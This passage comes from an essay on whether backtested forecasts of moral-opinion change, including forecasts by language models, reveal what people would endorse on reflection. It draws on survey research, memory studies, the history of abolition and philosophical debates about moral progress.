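A simple model shows how this could move a whole society. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the position with the advantage, and *p* its share in the whole population. At each step, people have a small chance *d* of hearing an argument for someone else's opinion. An argument from the other side persuades a conservative with probability *s*, whichever side that is. It persuades a liberal with probability *s* toward the favoured position but only (1 − *a*)*s* away from it, where *a* is the size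 of the advantage. Then

change in *l* = *ds* × [(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]

change in *c* = *ds* × (*p* − *c*)

Suppose the groups are equal in size, half of each holds the position at first, *a* is 0.4 and *ds* is 0.1. In the first step, liberal support rises by 1 point and conservative support doesn't change. In the second, conservative support rises by 0.05 points because conservatives now hear the favoured position defended slightly more often. Conservatives therefore follow liberals, much as Baldassarri and Park found that Republicans followed Democrats.

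The theory has held up well in later tests. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) tested it on American opinion about 35 policies. *Global directions of change in moral norms* used two international surveys and limited some analyses in advance to countries and questions with complete data.

| Test | Issues | Correlation between argument advantage and change | 95% range |
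|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35 | 0.79 | 0.62 to 0.89 |
| World and European Values Surveys, 50 societies | 10 | 0.87 | 0.53 to 0.97 |
| International Social Survey Programme, 14 societies | 15 | 0.54 | 0.04 to 0.83 |
| All available data, 94 societies | 33 | 0.63 | 0.36 to 0.83 |

Arguments about authority, loyalty and purity had the opposite relation to change (a correlation of −0.65). Opinion also moved faster in the favoured direction in societies that rely more on harm and fairness than on those concerns.

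These tests all have a form of look-ahead bias, because the researchers collected the argument ratings recently, after most of the change had happened. People who have lived through a successful campaign for gay rights know its fairness arguments well, while raters in 1973 might have chosen "harm" as an argument against gay rights. *Global directions of change in moral norms* acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether the ratings are stable over time.

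Strimling and colleagues' live forecasts avoid this problem. The 2021 round included 60 of their questions. The argument method got the direction of change right on 68 percent of them, compared with 60 percent for a projection of past trends. Its average squared error was 29.7, the same as the trend projection's and only a little better than the 32.7 for predicting no change. After seeing the results, the researchers decided to leave out 14 questions connected to the Capitol attack and the protests after George Floyd's murder. On the remaining questions, the argument method's error was 15.7, compared with 18.3 for the trend projection and 21.3 for predicting no change.

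The clearest failed prediction concerned legal immigrants. Harm, fairness and liberty arguments strongly favour giving them the same rights as citizens, yet support for this fell in the 25 countries with data. The researchers suggest that rising immigration changed the situation people were judging. They don't discuss another failed prediction. In 35 countries, acceptance of parents beating their children rose slightly, although the arguments favour the opposite view.

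### Persuasive and sound

All this is evidence that arguments help to move opinion. An experiment also supports the theory's central assumption. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, care and fairness arguments could move both liberals and conservatives, while more conservative arguments mostly persuaded people who were already conservative. Earlier experiments had mixed results.

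But the theory doesn't require a successful argument to be sound. In the model, an argument works because it is the kind the listener cares about, and it works equally well if its facts are false. Supporters of Prohibition had powerful harm arguments about drunken husbands who beat their wives and spent the rent. These arguments helped put the ban in the Constitution, but voters abandoned it within 14 years.

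People may also choose arguments to suit a conclusion they already hold. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* reports that Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues found that people often use harm arguments strategically in debates about women's bodily autonomy. If this is common, argument advantage measures which position is easier to defend in public. That could predict change very well even if the arguments had little to do with why people held their views.

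The theory also faces a philosophical objection. According to the theory, appeals to authority and purity lose ground because many people are unmoved by them, but this does not show that the appeals are mistaken. A religious conservative could accept every correlation in the table and conclude that modern societies have become insensitive to an important part of morality.

Still, the theory supports the reflection view more than an explanation based on party cues or cohort replacement would. Claims about harm can often be checked, for instance by studying whether the children of working mothers do worse. A position that wins because even its opponents recognise its reasons has passed at least one test that idealized endorsement would include. Finding out whether it would pass the others requires examining the particular arguments and the facts behind them.

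### Why Britain abolished slavery

British abolition is a good test of the role of reasons because historians have argued about its causes for generations. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed the act to end slavery in most of the empire.

Eric Williams explained British abolition in economic terms in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that the West Indian colonies were in decline and that industrial Britain no longer needed the slave system that had helped to enrich it. If so, abolition succeeded once it would cost Britain little. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still valuable and growing when Parliament voted to end the slave trade. His evidence persuaded many historians that Britain had acted against its economic interest, which makes moral motives more plausible.

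Moral motives still don't explain the timing. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown points out that many people in Britain disapproved of slavery long before the 1780s, but hardly anyone organised against it. Brown argues that the American Revolution gave people a motive to act on arguments they already had. Each side in the quarrel over liberty accused the other of hypocrisy about slavery, and after losing the colonies many Britons wanted to restore their nation's moral standing. Opposing the slave trade became a way to gain "moral capital", which reformers could also use for other causes, such as religious revival.

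The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson goes further in a 2014 lecture, *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress*. She argues that people with power over others tend to reason in their own favour, and that more thinking by the same people does little to correct this. In her view, contention corrects it, by which she means the ways people press their claims on those who would rather ignore them, from petitions and boycotts to revolts. In a later article, *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices*, quoted in a comment on a post by Hill and Sevilla, she writes that white abolitionists' appeals to the Golden Rule and to equality before God "settled nothing", because slavery's defenders disputed how such principles applied.

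Anderson's account makes the line between reflection and pressure harder to draw. The large revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 put pressure on Parliament, but it was also evidence against the planters' claim that enslaved people were content. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano published life stories that gave readers both an argument and facts that only former slaves could supply. If idealized endorsement includes being well informed, then hearing from people who had no voice before is part of reflection, even if others had to be forced to listen.

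A model that had predicted abolition from the arguments in print in 1770 would have been right partly for the wrong reasons. Those arguments supported abolition, but similar ones had been available for decades without much effect.

### Is recent change just drift?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that recent changes in values follow good reasons. Hanson argues that for most of history the world had many small cultures, and famine, disease or war destroyed those whose values served them badly. Today, in his view, cultures are fewer, larger, rich and peaceful, and their elites copy one another. Values now change faster, and selection against harmful ones is much weaker. Hanson calls this cultural drift, expects it to go wrong more often than right, and sees falling birth rates as a symptom.

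The evidence is against drift in the sense of random movement. *Global directions of change in moral norms* split its societies into two random groups 300 times and compared which opinions had gained and lost support in each. The correlation between the two groups was always between 0.57 and 0.95. The correlation between changes in earlier and later periods was 0.66. Values that wandered at random, as in Schwitzgebel's imagined culture, would not keep moving in the same direction in so many places.

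Hanson's version is compatible with this, because elites who copy one another would also push many countries the same way. *Global directions of change in moral norms* mentions a rival theory in which countries adopt the norms of a global elite to gain standing. To distinguish the elite theory from moral argument theory, researchers would need to know which opinions the elite theory predicts will change fastest, and nobody seems to have worked that out.

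A better reply is that Hanson uses the wrong standard for this purpose, because values that help a culture survive and spread need not be ones that well-informed people would endorse. Slavery and conquest served many cultures well for thousands of years. Weaker selection may therefore remove some bad values along with some useful ones. But this doesn't show that reflection now guides values in place of selection. Hanson challenges anyone who sees moral progress in the record to name the process that corrects errors, and for many changes it is hard to name one.

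### Labelling the episodes

A tester can't settle these debates, but can record how strong the evidence of reflection is for each episode. Hill and Sevilla tried something similar in about eight hours of research on whether moral philosophy had driven moral change. They asked whether people in different places had come up with the same idea independently, whether later campaigners quoted philosophers, and whether the key works argued from first principles or from facts. On women's rights, they found weak evidence that philosophers had supplied new ideas. On factory farming, the important early book was Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines* (1964), which mostly described the conditions. Philosophers then helped to organise and legitimise the concern.

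They also found that they had no settled way to decide between their hypotheses. A more careful procedure could have these steps:

1. A researcher who has not seen any model's forecasts writes a file on each episode. It contains the generational split, panel results if there are any, the dates of laws, wars and party switches, and samples of the arguments on both sides.
2. At least three coders, chosen for their differing politics, read the files without seeing the forecasts or one another's answers.
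3. The coders answer fixed questions. Did people learn relevant facts before opinion moved? Did those who changed their minds give reasons, and do the facts support them? Did people affected by the practice gain a hearing? Did opinion move just after a law, a party switch or a shock?
4. Each coder labels the episode "mostly reflective", "mixed", "mostly other causes" or "can't tell".
5. The tester publishes the labels before opening the forecasts.

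Coders who knew that a model had predicted an episode correctly might look harder for signs of reflection in it, so the tester hides the forecasts from them. They will still know how each dispute ended, and may attribute the changes they like to reflection. To check for this, the tester can ask them afterward for their own views on each issue. If opponents of the death penalty attribute its decline to reflection and its comeback in the 1970s to panic, while supporters say the reverse, the labels are measuring the coders' approval of each change.

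Here is how four episodes might look on the evidence so far. The labels are only provisional.

| Episode | Signs of reflection | Signs of other causes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| British abolition | Testimony from former slaves; action against economic interest | American Revolution; fear of revolts | Mixed |
| US acceptance of same-sex relations, 1991–2018 | Fairness arguments; lasting change among adults | Cohort replacement; party leaders | Mixed |
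| US views on free speech for advocates of military rule, 2018–2021 | New evidence of the danger | One shocking event; change of survey mode | Can't tell |
| Republican support for same-sex marriage, 2021–2026 | No obvious new facts or arguments | Split between the parties | Mostly other causes |

The tester should report how well the coders agree beyond what chance would produce. For two coders, a common measure is

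κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If coders give the same label to 70 percent of episodes and would have matched on 40 percent by chance, κ is (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.5, which is only moderate agreement. Agreement on historical episodes could well be lower. When coders disagree about an episode after reading the same file, the tester should keep all their labels and run the later analysis with each one, since an average would hide the disagreement.

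## Asking people to judge their own change of view

Coders have to infer why opinion changed. A tester could instead ask people who changed their minds whether they are glad they did. A person's later approval of a change in their own or their society's views is called retrospective endorsement.

Asking people to judge their own change of view is attractive because they have held both views. A man who supported a ban on interracial marriage at 25 and rejects it at 50 knows how the ban looked to a supporter. If he approves of having changed, that seems like some evidence that he would also approve on reflection. If he regrets the change, something other than good reasons may have caused it.

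The method only works if there are people who changed their view and can be asked about it. Where cohort replacement caused most of a shift, as with American views of premarital sex, many who held the old view died without changing it. Those who did change also have to remember what they used to think.

### Remembering an old opinion

Goethals and Reckman (1973) asked high school students for their views on busing, the practice of sending pupils to schools farther away to achieve racial integration. A couple of weeks later, according to the popular account *Our Secret Attitude Changes*, the students discussed the issue in small groups with others who shared their view. Each group also included someone working for the researchers, who argued strongly for the other side, and the students tended to move toward that person's position. When they tried to recall their original answers, they gave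 ones closer to their new opinion than to what they had actually said.

Markus (1986) found the same bias in political opinions over a much longer period by comparing what members of an American panel said in 1973 with what they remembered in 1982.

In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) ran a modern version with psychology students. The students first rated the claim that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, from 1 (completely disbelieve) to 9 (completely believe). The researchers selected students with clear views on either side. Six to eleven weeks later, these students read a randomly assigned text arguing for or against spanking. They then gave their current view and tried to recall their first answer. The table reverses the scores of students who initially believed in spanking, so that 1 always means the strongest support for a student's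 original side.

| | First answer | After reading | Recalled first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (128 students), opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, agreeing text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2 (117 students), opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, agreeing text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

In both experiments, students who read the opposing text moved by nearly 1.8 points but remembered a move of only 0.44. Some of the measured change is an artefact, because the researchers picked students with strong views, whose answers would probably have drifted toward the middle anyway, as they did among students who read the agreeing text. With that drift subtracted, the students still failed to notice more than 60 percent of their change. Those who remembered the text better were no better at recalling their own earlier view.

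The average student ended up less sure but still slightly on the original side, so these results provide little evidence about full conversions. The belief was also a factual one, about whether spanking works, and a person might remember a moral conviction better.

Ross (1989) proposed that people rarely retrieve an old attitude directly. Instead, they start from their present attitude and adjust it according to a theory about how much people like them tend to change. On this account, they will recall too little change if they assume that opinions are stable and too much if they assume that people have changed.

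Both errors appear in national surveys. *Recalling Attitudes* (Smith 1982) describes a test in that year's General Social Survey, which asked people for their current views and their views ten years earlier. Smith weighted the answers to match the generations interviewed in the early 1970s. In 1972, 39.3 percent of white respondents favoured laws against interracial marriage. In 1982, 40.5 percent of the same generations favoured them, but 47 percent recalled having favoured them ten years earlier. As a group they had hardly changed, but they remembered becoming more tolerant. A tester who asked whether they approved of this change would have collected approval of a change that mostly did not happen.

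People got the direction of change wrong on Communism. They overestimated by 26.5 points the share of them who had called it the worst form of government in 1973. Smith suggests they may have been thinking of the anti-Communism of the McCarthy era two decades earlier.

Most individuals nevertheless reported no change. On interracial marriage, 93 percent gave the same answer for 1982 and for ten years earlier. When the GSS had asked the same people the question twice within about six weeks, only 86 percent repeated their answer. People's current views therefore matched their memory of their views a decade earlier more often than answers given weeks apart matched each other, although asking about current and remembered views back to back probably contributed.

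*Measuring Once Twice* (Jaspers, Lubbers and De Graaf, 2009) compared Dutch people's views on euthanasia, homosexuality and migrants in 1995 with how the same people recalled those views in 2006. Their recall was strongly biased toward consistency with their current views, and the overall trend they remembered was biased too. People who said they were more certain remembered better, but almost no other group did. *The Noise of the Vote Recall Question* (Dassonneville and Hooghe, 2017) found that memory of a definite act is also unreliable, since voters in Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands switched parties considerably more often than their recalled votes suggested.

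### Misjudging society's past

People who judge a change in society's views face a similar problem, because they may be wrong about the past they are comparing with the present. Mastroianni and Dana (2022) asked participants to estimate what percentage of the public had held various opinions in different years. Mastroianni summarises the conclusion in the title of a newsletter post, *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, and warns that such mistakes can be self-fulfilling, because someone who wrongly believes that a view is spreading may adopt it to fit in.

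*The accuracy of gist*, a later reanalysis that draws on that study and two others, challenges the standard behind this. It argues that people can learn the general course of opinion from news and conversation without retaining exact polling figures. Knowing the general course may be enough for retrospective endorsement, since a person can judge whether a rise in support for a policy was good without knowing whether support was 30 or 40 percent in 1980. But a mistake about the direction of change, as with Communism, would make the judgement worthless.

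People also tend to believe that morality is declining. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, collected 177 survey questions that asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether morality had changed. On 84 percent of the questions, a majority said it had declined, and people were as likely to report a decline at the start of the period as at the end. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

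Mastroianni and Gilbert checked whether people were right by using 107 survey questions about the present, such as whether people mostly try to be helpful. Survey organisations had repeated each question over at least ten years. If kindness and honesty had been falling for decades, the answers should have got worse, but they did not. The researchers attribute the illusion to people hearing more bad than good about their contemporaries, and to bad memories fading faster than good ones.

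This evidence doesn't rule out that people's standards fell along with their neighbours' behaviour, in which case they would have kept giving the same answers. This is the problem of measurement invariance again. Mastroianni and Gilbert's case is stronger for the more concrete questions, such as how often someone has carried a stranger's bags.

The belief in decline coexists with approval of particular changes. In the same collection of surveys, 59 percent of Americans said the treatment of African Americans had improved, and 50 percent said the same about the treatment of gay people. A tester would therefore get opposite verdicts on the same decades depending on whether the question was about "moral values" or a specific issue.

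### A conversation with 1930

The Time Machine experiment by Yakura and colleagues tested whether contact with old texts could change this picture of the past. In it, 240 people in the United States and Britain rated on a seven-point scale how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. About half then talked with talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, and the rest with GPT-5.5. They also played a game in which they predicted the model's moral verdicts and reasons, for instance on a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support the household. Afterward they repeated their ratings.

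| | talkie: before | talkie: after | GPT-5.5: before | GPT-5.5: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of people 100 years ago | 5.49 | 4.66 | 5.54 | 5.39 |
| Rating of people 20 years ago | 5.62 | 5.24 | 5.65 | 5.45 |
| Today minus 100 years ago | −0.80 | 0.07 | −0.61 | −0.54 |

Perceived decline over the century shrank by 0.87 points in the talkie group and by 0.08 in the other group. The difference of 0.79 (95 percent range 0.44 to 1.15) is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ratings of people today hardly changed, and nearly all of the shift came from lower ratings of the past.

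The experiment shows that a session of about 20 minutes can noticeably change how people compare the present with the past. It is much weaker evidence that their new view was more accurate. Nobody surveyed everyday kindness in the 1920s, and the repeated questions that Mastroianni and Gilbert used go back only to 1965. Talkie learned from published writing, which can't show how people treated their neighbours. Participants mostly asked it about women, race and sexuality, and may have rated the period lower on kindness and honesty because they disliked its answers.

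The comparison also mixes several possible causes, because the two models differ in size, style and ability, and people in the talkie group knew they were talking to a model of the past. Yakura and colleagues suggest using talkie's modern twin as a closer control. They collected the second ratings within minutes, so the study doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

People who had talked with talkie were more likely than other participants to say that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present. They were not significantly more likely to say that it had made them reconsider their own values (a difference of 0.25 points on a seven-point scale), and this is the most informative result for retrospective endorsement. One participant wrote, "It made me wonder what we believe now that future generations will find shocking." But most seem to have judged the views of 1930 by the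 values they already had.

### What better memory would not fix

Panel records can correct false memories. If a woman insists that she always supported same-sex marriage, a tester can look up what she said in 2004. But a second problem is that even people with perfect memories would tend to approve of whatever view they now hold. Someone who has sincerely come to think the death penalty is wrong will usually be glad to have changed their mind.

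Ruth and Daniel are two invented people who changed their minds about the death penalty. Ruth supported it in 1990 and now opposes it because she read about innocent people on death row. Daniel moved from opposing it to supporting it over the same period because he sat through a murder trial and came to believe that some crimes deserve death. Both remember their old views accurately, can explain what changed their minds, and say they see the matter more clearly now, so both changes pass the test of retrospective endorsement.

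Suppose two people change their views in opposite directions and each endorses their own change. If full information and careful reflection would lead them to the same answer, at least one of them has endorsed a move away from it. But people's deepest values may differ, so reflection might leave them with different answers. Both endorsements could then be correct, but a tester still could not infer from them which way public opinion would move if everyone reflected.

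The spanking experiments come close to a real case. The researchers randomly assigned each student a text to read, so chance determined which students read arguments against their own side. The researchers did not ask whether the students approved of their new views, but it would be surprising if believers who had become doubtful approved and disbelievers who had become doubtful did not.

One person can also endorse opposite changes at different times. Someone who followed the majority in Gallup's polls would have moved toward supporting the death penalty after 1966 and might have moved away from it again by 2026. This person would probably have approved of the first change if asked in 1994, and would probably approve of its reversal if asked today.

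A simple calculation shows how little such approval is worth. Suppose people endorse 95 percent of the changes that came from good reflection and 90 percent of those that did not, and that the two kinds are equally common. Then

P(reflective | endorsed) = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

P(reflective | not endorsed) = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10) ≈ 33%

In an invented example, an endorsement raises the probability from 50 to 51 percent, while a refusal to endorse lowers it to 33 percent. Refusals will be more informative than endorsements whenever nearly everyone approves of their own changes. A tester should pay close attention to people who say they hold a view but distrust how they came to it, for example because they drifted along with their friends.

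### A better interview

A more useful study would start before anyone changed their mind and would keep people's reasons as well as their answers.

1. At the first interview, people give their view on an issue, their reasons in their own words, and the facts they think matter most.
2. They also judge possible causes of a future change. Would they trust a change of mind that came from new facts, from meeting those affected, from a party leader or from friends? They answer without knowing which view they will later hold.
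3. Short interviews every year or two record what they have read and experienced, and whether a new answer has lasted, since many changed answers in surveys are temporary.
4. About ten years later, they give their current view and try to recall the old one, which measures their memory error.
5. A random half then see their original answer and reasons. Everyone says whether they approve of the change, and those who saw their old reasons also say what was wrong with them.

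The second step helps the most in telling whether a person approves of how their view changed or only of the view they ended up with. The tester can count a change as endorsed only if the person accepted that kind of cause beforehand and still approves afterward. If Ruth said in 1990 that new facts should change her mind and that her friends' opinions should not, the tester can check whether the new facts or her friends' opinions came first. Interviewing people yearly helps here because they are often unaware of what changed their minds, as *Our Secret Attitude Changes* notes.

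The fifth step has to use each person's own words. In *Testing a Cue-list to Aid Attitude Recall in Surveys*, van der Vaart (2009) studied a Dutch panel of 1,187 young adults. He tried to help people remember how they had felt about unemployment four years earlier by reading them a standard list of its advantages and disadvantages. The list made recall worse among those who had been unemployed at the time. They remembered a more favourable attitude than they had reported, perhaps because the list reminded them of benefits they had not been thinking about.

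The tester should compare how often people who moved in opposite directions endorse their change. Suppose 90 percent of 200 people who became more accepting of euthanasia endorse their change, and so do 88 percent of 120 people who became less accepting. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7, so endorsement gives no reason to prefer either direction. A large difference would be more informative, but people who moved with the majority may have had more encouragement to feel good about their change.

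Showing people their old answers could also make them defensive, or tempt them to invent a respectable reason for having changed. The half who aren't shown their old answers provide a comparison. Some people will remember their earlier answers without help, as *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) found in a German panel, but fewer should after ten years. The bigger drawback is the wait. Most existing panels recorded answers without reasons, so a tester who started now would have the first results in the late 2030s.

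## What forecasting success says about idealized endorsement

A study that interviews people before and after they change their minds would take about ten years. Even then, it would record what people approve of after living with a new view, which may not be what they would approve of on reflection. A backtest score would arrive much sooner, so it is tempting to treat a good score as evidence about idealized endorsement. That inference needs four premises:

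1. The model predicted past changes in moral opinion.
2. Those changes moved opinion toward what people would endorse if they were well informed and had reflected carefully.
3. The model succeeded because it had worked out what people would endorse on reflection.
4. The same skill will work on changes that have not happened yet.

A backtest checks only whether a model predicted past changes. Published tests give little evidence that language models can do even this, since they have barely beaten simple rules and look-ahead bias may explain part of their success. Even if a future model, trained only on text from before the cutoff, clearly beat the trend line on a full list of issues, anyone who wanted to trust its predictions of what people would endorse on reflection would still have to defend the other three premises.

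### The case that history moves toward reflection

The philosopher Michael Huemer has made perhaps the boldest case that moral change follows good reasons. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), he argues that history supports moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. His evidence is a long shift toward treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity, and opposing needless coercion and violence. Huemer calls these values liberal, but "liberal" answers in survey research also include views on government spending.

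Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has now outlawed slavery. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and about half were when Huemer wrote. Huemer argues that these changes can't be a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go either way, because they fit one moral outlook across many issues, have run in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society.

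To explain the shift, Huemer proposes that people can recognise moral truths to a limited extent, though emotion and upbringing bias them. In any society, a few people are slightly less biased than most, but their views usually go only a little beyond the accepted one. John Locke, for example, argued in the seventeenth century for tolerating other religions but not for tolerating atheists. Such reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and to hold more influential positions, so the accepted view shifts slightly towards theirs, and the next reformers start from there.

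If Huemer is right, someone who knew the moral truth could have predicted some of what people would later believe. The explanation also works without assuming that there is a moral truth. Reformers who are better informed and less biased than their neighbours are about the closest real examples of people who have reflected well, so a society that keeps following them would move toward idealized endorsement.

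However, the explanation fits changes over centuries better than changes over decades. Huemer finds it difficult to think of any issue on which attitudes have become less liberal, and he cites adultery as an example of the trend because it was once grounds for execution and is now grounds for divorce. Yet the share of Americans who call extramarital sex "always wrong" rose by 15 points between 1976 and 2018. Huemer also expects societies to converge, while Jackson and Medvedev found that national values have moved further apart since the 1980s. These findings don't refute a theory about centuries, but most backtests cover only a few decades. Over that period, even a real long-term tendency could be too weak for a tester to infer which changes moved opinion toward what people would endorse on reflection.

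Schwitzgebel's suggested survey of many cultures could help distinguish moral improvement from random change. Suppose the best attitude toward some practice is +0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1. If societies tend to improve, one that starts at −0.6 should rise toward +0.8 with some setbacks, and one that starts near +0.8 should return there whenever it moves away.

Even a clear direction might not be a moral one. The philosopher François Kammerer suggested to Schwitzgebel that the dominance of capitalism could also produce an arc. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's post suggested that a random walk with momentum could too. Suppose opinion first moves up or down by chance, then has a 90 percent chance each decade of continuing in the same direction. A run in one direction will last a century on average, and people living through it will see an arc. A forecaster who always extends the trend will be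 right nine times in ten, even though chance set the original direction.

Schwitzgebel's answer is to compare cultures, since separate random walks should go in different directions. *Global directions of change in moral norms* found similar movement across societies, but this rules out momentum only if the societies did not influence one another.

### Other explanations for the same trend

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies to Huemer that societies and movements influenced one another. The American Revolution set a precedent for the French one, and India's independence movement inspired others. Countries negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through the United Nations, just after a world war had given them a shared reason to want it. Campaigns on different issues also borrowed from one another. For example, movements for racial and sexual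 equality both appealed to rights. Many societies grew richer, healthier and better educated over the same period, which could have changed their values without any insight into moral truth.

*Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015), a dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, uses clothing to argue that a consistent trend need not lead toward the truth. Rulers in France and China once wore elaborate robes, and their successors dressed much more simply. The change was consistent and widespread, but nobody thinks it revealed the objectively correct way to dress. One character adds that Western countries had been building colonies for three centuries by 1750, so someone using Huemer's reasoning then might have concluded that history was moving toward colonialism. Huemer's own list of moral progress includes the end of colonial empires.

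Agreement by itself is also weak evidence of good reasoning. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (Hassan, 2019) points out that people can come to agree because a speaker is eloquent or good-looking, or because they fear standing out. It cites a 1930s experiment in which people watched a spot of light that only appeared to move. Their reports of the movement were very different at first but converged once they had to describe what they saw to the group. Anyone who appeals to moral agreement therefore needs separate historical evidence that people agreed for good reasons.

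These replies weaken Huemer's realism more than they weaken the claim that change tracks reflection, because some of the causes they offer are forms of reflection. Hopster gives weight to lessons from history, hearing from previously excluded groups, and consistency. For example, a dog owner who condemns dog fighting but buys factory-farmed meat may feel pressure to find a relevant difference or change one of these views. Well-informed and careful people would do all of these things whether or not moral truths exist. *Moral Teleology* takes a similar middle position, defending a moderate direction in moral history while denying that realism explains it.

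But consistency doesn't determine which way a view should change. The dog owner could also become consistent by no longer objecting to dog fighting, and Hopster acknowledges that the same kind of reasoning can lead people to care about fewer beings.

Robin Hanson raises a different objection in *Testing Moral Progress*, one that makes successful forecasting itself look suspicious. People who learn rationally should not be able to predict which way their own beliefs will move. Suppose a woman is 40 percent confident that eating meat is wrong, and thinks a book on the subject is equally likely to raise her confidence to 70 percent or lower it to 10. The average of those outcomes is 40 percent, which matches her current confidence. If she expected to end up at 70 percent, she should already be there. Hanson would therefore not expect steady, predictable trends from a society of rational moral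 learners.

Predictable opinion change counts against the idea that everyone learns efficiently, but not against Huemer's account, in which most people are biased and follow reformers slowly. An observer who knows about the bias can predict its correction, just as a teacher can predict which mistakes a class will stop making. Cohort replacement can also produce a predictable trend even if each person's beliefs are unpredictable. Still, someone who treats predictability as a sign of reflection has to explain why people were slow to accept reasons that were already available.

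The evidence supports a limited version of the second premise, that some changes moved opinion toward what people would endorse on reflection. It doesn't justify assuming this of every shift in a backtest, so a tester needs evidence about what caused each one.

### How much a pass should change one's mind

Even where opinion did move toward reflection, a model could have predicted the change by extending the trend. Bayes' rule shows how far a successful test should raise the probability that it did something better. Call a model a tracker if it predicts change by working out what people would endorse on reflection, and a trend-follower if it only extends past movement. If these are the only possibilities, then

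P(tracker | pass) = P(pass | tracker) × P(tracker) ÷ [P(pass | tracker) × P(tracker) + P(pass | trend-follower) × P(trend-follower)]

Suppose the tester starts with a probability of 0.20 that the model is a tracker. On ordinary cases, where opinion mostly continued its trend, a trend-follower passes with probability 0.8 and a tracker with probability 0.9. After a pass, the probability is

0.9 × 0.20 ÷ (0.9 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.80) = 0.18 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.22

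The tester has learned almost nothing, because both kinds of model usually pass. If the tester instead chooses cases in which opinion eventually moved against the trend and in the direction reflection pointed, a trend-follower might pass with probability 0.2 and a tracker with probability 0.7. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Cases in the test | Trend-follower passes | Tracker passes | P(tracker) after a pass | P(tracker) after a failure |
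|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Trend and reflection point apart | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

To raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.95, the model would have to pass 37 ordinary independent tests, but only four on cases where trend and reflection lead to different predictions. Since moral history offers few independent episodes, choosing such cases matters much more than adding ordinary ones.

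Look-ahead bias weakens even the better test. Suppose there is also a 0.20 probability that the model has absorbed later knowledge or present-day values, which leaves 0.60 for the trend-follower. A model with such a leak might pass with probability 0.9 on cases where opinion broke with its trend and ended up at today's view. The probability that the model is a tracker then rises only to

0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.12 + 0.18) ≈ 0.32

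A leak would now be the most likely explanation, with a probability of 0.41. Zhang and Stadie found that leaked outcomes helped most on the hardest questions, so the cases that best reveal that a forecaster is only following trends are also the ones where a leak looks most like insight.

### Who decides where reflection pointed?

To find cases where the trend went against careful reflection, a tester has to know what reflection supported at the time. Compulsory sterilization in the United States seems a clear example. It was still spreading in 1927, but most people today would say that careful reflection already counted against it.

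The tester's main evidence that people would have rejected a past view on reflection is probably that people now reject it. But treating today's view as the reflective one assumes that opinion moved toward what people would endorse on reflection, which is one of the premises the test was meant to support. A model that had only absorbed today's values would pass.

Whether a tester labels a model a tracker can also depend on the tester's own views, just as coders' views can affect their judgments of why opinion moved. Suppose a model with a 1966 cutoff had predicted the rise in American support for the death penalty. A tester who supports the death penalty might count this as evidence that the model is a tracker, while one who opposes it would not, even though they agree about every poll.

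When a dispute depends on facts, a tester can sometimes judge which side better information supported without taking a moral position. Suppose both sides at the cutoff agreed that a policy was justified only if it reduced crime, and later research showed that it did not. The tester would have to find that agreement in documents from before the cutoff, so that nobody could invent it afterward.

In such cases, as in Fred's mistake about the diamond, a person already has a goal and is wrong about how to reach it. Success on these cases would be real evidence that a model can correct factual errors. It would be much weaker evidence about disputes in which people agree on the facts but weigh liberty, loyalty or the interests of animals differently, which are the disputes people most want help with.

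A tester could also measure a modest form of reflection directly. A random sample of people would spend several weeks studying the evidence on an issue, hearing from those affected and discussing it with people who disagree with them, while a similar group did none of this. If the first group's opinions moved against the national trend, the issue would qualify for the test. A few weeks of study would leave people far from fully informed, but whether an issue qualified would not depend on the tester's own opinion or on how the dispute later ended.

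### Treating a reversal as noise

GPT-4o predicted that acceptance of same-sex relations would keep rising, but acceptance fell in 2024. Ghenis treats the fall as probably short-term noise in a 48-year trend, and suggests that a polarized election year and the change in survey mode help explain it. On this view, the goal is to predict what people would value after extended reflection in a world of abundance, with good information and no political manipulation, rather than the results of the next survey.

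This is partly reasonable, since a short decline doesn't refute a forecast of a long-term rise, and acceptance in 2024 was still about five times as high as in 1973. But the election doesn't explain the timing well. Gallup's measure had already dropped by May 2023, and it was lower still in 2026.

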